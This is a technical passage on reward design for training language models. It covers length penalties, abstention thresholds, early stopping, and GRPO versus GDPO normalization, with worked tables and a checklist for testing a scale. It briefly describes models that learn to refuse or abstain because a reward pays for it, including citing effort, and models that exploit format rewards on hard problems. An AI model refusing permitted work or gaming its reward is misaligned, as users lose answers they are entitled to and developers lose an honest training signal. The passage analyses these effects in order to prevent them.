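| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

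The hand-set weights made the model safer but also more likely to refuse safe requests. Multiplying the weights by 10 without rescaling the helpfulness score increased their relative influence and had a large effect on style. The published table appears to have its first two column headings swapped, so the figures here follow the paper's text.

Like other training on rankings, this fitting doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. The formula requires the better response to lead by 1, whether the worse one is a clumsy refusal or instructions for a crime. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too.

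### A length charge raises the answering threshold

Even well-chosen numbers can have unintended effects when a developer adds them together. Suppose every response is charged g per token. Let La be the length of an answer and Lb the length of an abstention. On the ternary scale, their average rewards are

answering: (1 + lambda)q − lambda − g × La

abstaining: −g × Lb

so answering is better when q is above

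[lambda + g(La − Lb)] / (1 + lambda)

An answer usually takes more tokens than an abstention, so the charge raises the threshold. If only correct answers are charged, the threshold is lambda / (1 + lambda − g × La). The table assumes the answer's extra charge is 0.4.

| Lambda | Threshold, no length charge | Every response charged | Only correct answers charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
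| 1 | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 90% | 94% | 93.8% |

A reward for brevity can therefore increase refusals when the developer only wanted shorter answers. In the first row, abstaining can earn more reward than answering, even though errors carry no penalty. Once the extra length penalty for answering reaches 1, an ideal agent never answers, whatever the value of lambda.

The effect is strongest on questions that need long answers. With lambda at 1 and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, an answer 1,000 tokens longer than an abstention needs a 55% chance of being right to match the expected reward of abstaining, and one 8,000 tokens longer needs 90%. Lowering lambda can restore the intended threshold at only one length.

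Models seem to respond to this kind of pressure, since they cited effort or time in many of their abstentions on Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles.

### Stopping partway through

A model that reasons for 4,000 tokens before writing "I don't know" saves almost no computation by abstaining. Davidov and colleagues let the model abstain by stopping at any token. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Under their rule, the model stops when its chance of eventually being right falls below the reward for stopping.

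They trained a small network on the model's internal activity to estimate that chance. They generated complete solutions, labelled each right or wrong, and taught the network to predict the label from every point in the text. They did not retrain the language model, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to stop at the right time.

They tested the rule on two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when the models abstained on 90% of them.

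| Model | No abstention | Best method deciding before the solution | Best method deciding after 100 tokens | Deciding at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These accuracies cover only the few problems the models answered. Per hundred problems, Phi-3 went from 16 correct and 84 wrong answers to about 6 correct and 4 wrong, which would suit almost anyone who minds errors. Qwen lost about 34 correct answers to avoid 56 errors, which would suit only users who mind an error at least 0.6 times as much as they value a correct answer.

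Waiting for more evidence uses tokens, so the method saved fewer than deciding before the solution did. It saved 63–86% as many at a 10% abstention rate and 92–95% as many at a 90% rate. A network trained on school problems worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself.

Under the paper's rule, a higher reward for stopping makes the model stop more often, and in its results, accuracy on the remaining problems rose with the abstention rate. This implies that a higher reward makes the remaining answers more accurate, although the paper states that a lower reward does.

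The rule can also stop too early. Suppose stopping earns 0.5 and the chance of success is 40%, but the next few lines will show whether it is really 80% or zero, with equal probability. Continuing and then deciding earns 0.65 on average, because the model can still stop and earn 0.5 if the chance turns out to be zero. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a check at a fixed later point can do better when a poor start may recover.

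With a length penalty, the chance of being right needed to justify continuing falls as the solution progresses, because the penalty for tokens already written can't be undone. If lambda is 1 and reaching an answer will add a length penalty of 0.4, continuing requires a 70% chance of being right. Halfway through, the remaining penalty is 0.2 and a 60% chance is enough.

### Normalizing rewards separately

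The training algorithm can also change the balance between rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that GRPO adds each response's rewards together before dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two responses and one earns neither of two yes-or-no rewards, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results using the developer's weights, and then rescales the advantages across the batch.

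Replacing GRPO with GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81% in five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use tools. Keeping GRPO but dropping its division left correct formatting at 0%, although the same change had given better results in other experiments.

However, separate normalization changes the relative weights that the developer chose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and staying within a length limit earns another 1. A correct answer over the limit and a wrong one within it then have the same total. The table shows the advantages in an invented group of eight answers, leaving out GDPO's final rescaling. As an alternative, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward but divides it by a number based on how the rewards are correlated.

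| Response | Count | Total reward | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 3 | 2 | +1.29 | +1.38 | +0.56 |
| Right, long | 1 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 | −0.34 |
| Wrong, short | 4 | 1 | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.34 |

GDPO penalizes the long correct answer much more than the short wrong ones, because exceeding the limit is rare in this group and rare faults get more weight. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows mathematically that, with separate normalization, answers with equal total rewards can receive different advantages. The paper presents this as useful extra information, but it is a drawback for a developer who chose the numbers to express a trade-off.

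Normalizing each reward separately makes more sense when the rewards have no common unit. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines one reward for agreement and format with another for the model's certainty. When the two were added before normalization, the one that varied more dominated, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. If a developer has already expressed the rewards in minutes or money, adding them before normalizing preserves the intended trade-off.

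On coding tasks, Hu and colleagues found that CorrGRPO had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes they tried. It reached 51.5% with the largest model, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other.

### A length reward that depends on being right

Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. They attribute this to models maximizing the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

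A short response earns the length reward, w, whether it is right or wrong, so an ideal agent would accept a drop of up to w in its chance of being right to stay under the limit. When w is 0.5, that is still a drop of 50 percentage points, which may be another reason Liu and colleagues saw a clear increase in long responses to AIME problems only at 0.25. A short "I don't know" would also earn w, so this reward could encourage refusals.

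They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, which removes that incentive. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any short response rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, any short response rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, only short correct answers rewarded | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, only short correct answers rewarded | 57.7% | 12.3% |

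Making the length reward conditional improved accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO. With GDPO, the model became more accurate than before training and still kept most responses short. Changing the weight also had steadier effects once the reward was conditional.

### What developers disclose

The French company Mistral published the values it used to train its first reasoning models in *Magistral* (2025):

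| Feature of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0, with no further grading |
| Correct format | 0.1 |
| Correct answer | 0.9 more |
| Close to or over the maximum length | Up to 0.1 less |
| Problem, reasoning and answer in the same language | 0.1 more |

The report's description of these rewards gives no value for abstaining. If the grader marks a correctly formatted "I don't know" as wrong, abstaining earns the same as a wrong guess, so the answering threshold is zero. A right answer earns 0.9 more than a wrong one, so an ideal agent would give up about 11 percentage points of accuracy to avoid mixing languages or incurring the full length penalty. Mistral's training subtracts each group's mean reward and then rescales across a larger batch, which preserves these ratios within a group.

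*R3S* (2026), a paper on multilingual reasoning, uses a similar scale of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 for anything else. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) warns that rewarding format in wrong answers can lead a model to exploit the reward on hard problems. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the *R3S* scale gives it 0.1 for good format, and the chance of being right adds only 0.018 to its expected reward.

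Published scales can have less obvious consequences. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) includes a reward of −2 for a broken format and 0.5 for a valid one, minus a penalty for exceeding a word limit. In its most direct mode the limit is 120 words, and a validly formatted response with 720 words of reasoning also scores −2. With any more reasoning, it scores lower on this part of the reward than a malformed response.

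Hu and colleagues publish a seven-part scale for code. A program that runs but fails a test earns at least 0.4, while a response without a program earns at most 0.05, so the model should always submit a program. The scale also gives up to 0.3 for resembling the reference solution, the kind of reward that Knox and colleagues warn about. But a failing program earns at most 0.7 and a passing one at least 1, so resemblance can't make up for a failed test.

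A developer may have used a value that its report leaves out. Lambert cautions that reports on reasoning models may omit techniques their developers used.

### Checking a scale before training

Suppose the developer of the tax assistant plans to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error, and to subtract 0.0001 for each token in any response. The developer can test this scale with a calculator.

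1. **List the responses and their rewards.** The list should include failures as well as the responses the developer wants.

   | Response | Tokens | Reward |
   |---|---|---|
   | Correct | 3,000 | 0.70 |
   | Correct, hard question | 8,500 | 0.15 |
   | Empty, graded as an abstention | 0 | 0 |
   | "I don't know" | 500 | −0.05 |
   | Wrong | 3,000 | −3.30 |

   The empty response earns more than the honest abstention. Grading it as an error fixes this.

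2. **Calculate the threshold at several lengths.** It should be 75%, but the length charge raises it to 81% for the typical question and 95% for the hard one. Cutting the charge to 0.00002 per token brings these down to 76% and 79%.

3. **Allow for the grader's mistakes.** If a hand-checked sample shows that the grader accepts only 95% of correct answers, the thresholds rise to 80% and 83%. Improving the grader is the best remedy. Otherwise, lowering lambda to 2.4 brings them back to 76% and 79%.

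4. **Put the gambles to the people who bear the consequences.** The developer could ask employees whether they would rather have an answer with a one-in-four chance of being wrong or be sent to a colleague. If most prefer the colleague, lambda is too low.

5. **Work out the advantages for a few invented groups.** If eight correct answers fall into two equal sets that differ by 50 tokens, GRPO's division makes that difference count as much as the one between right and wrong. The developer should change the normalization or the length reward before paying for a training run.
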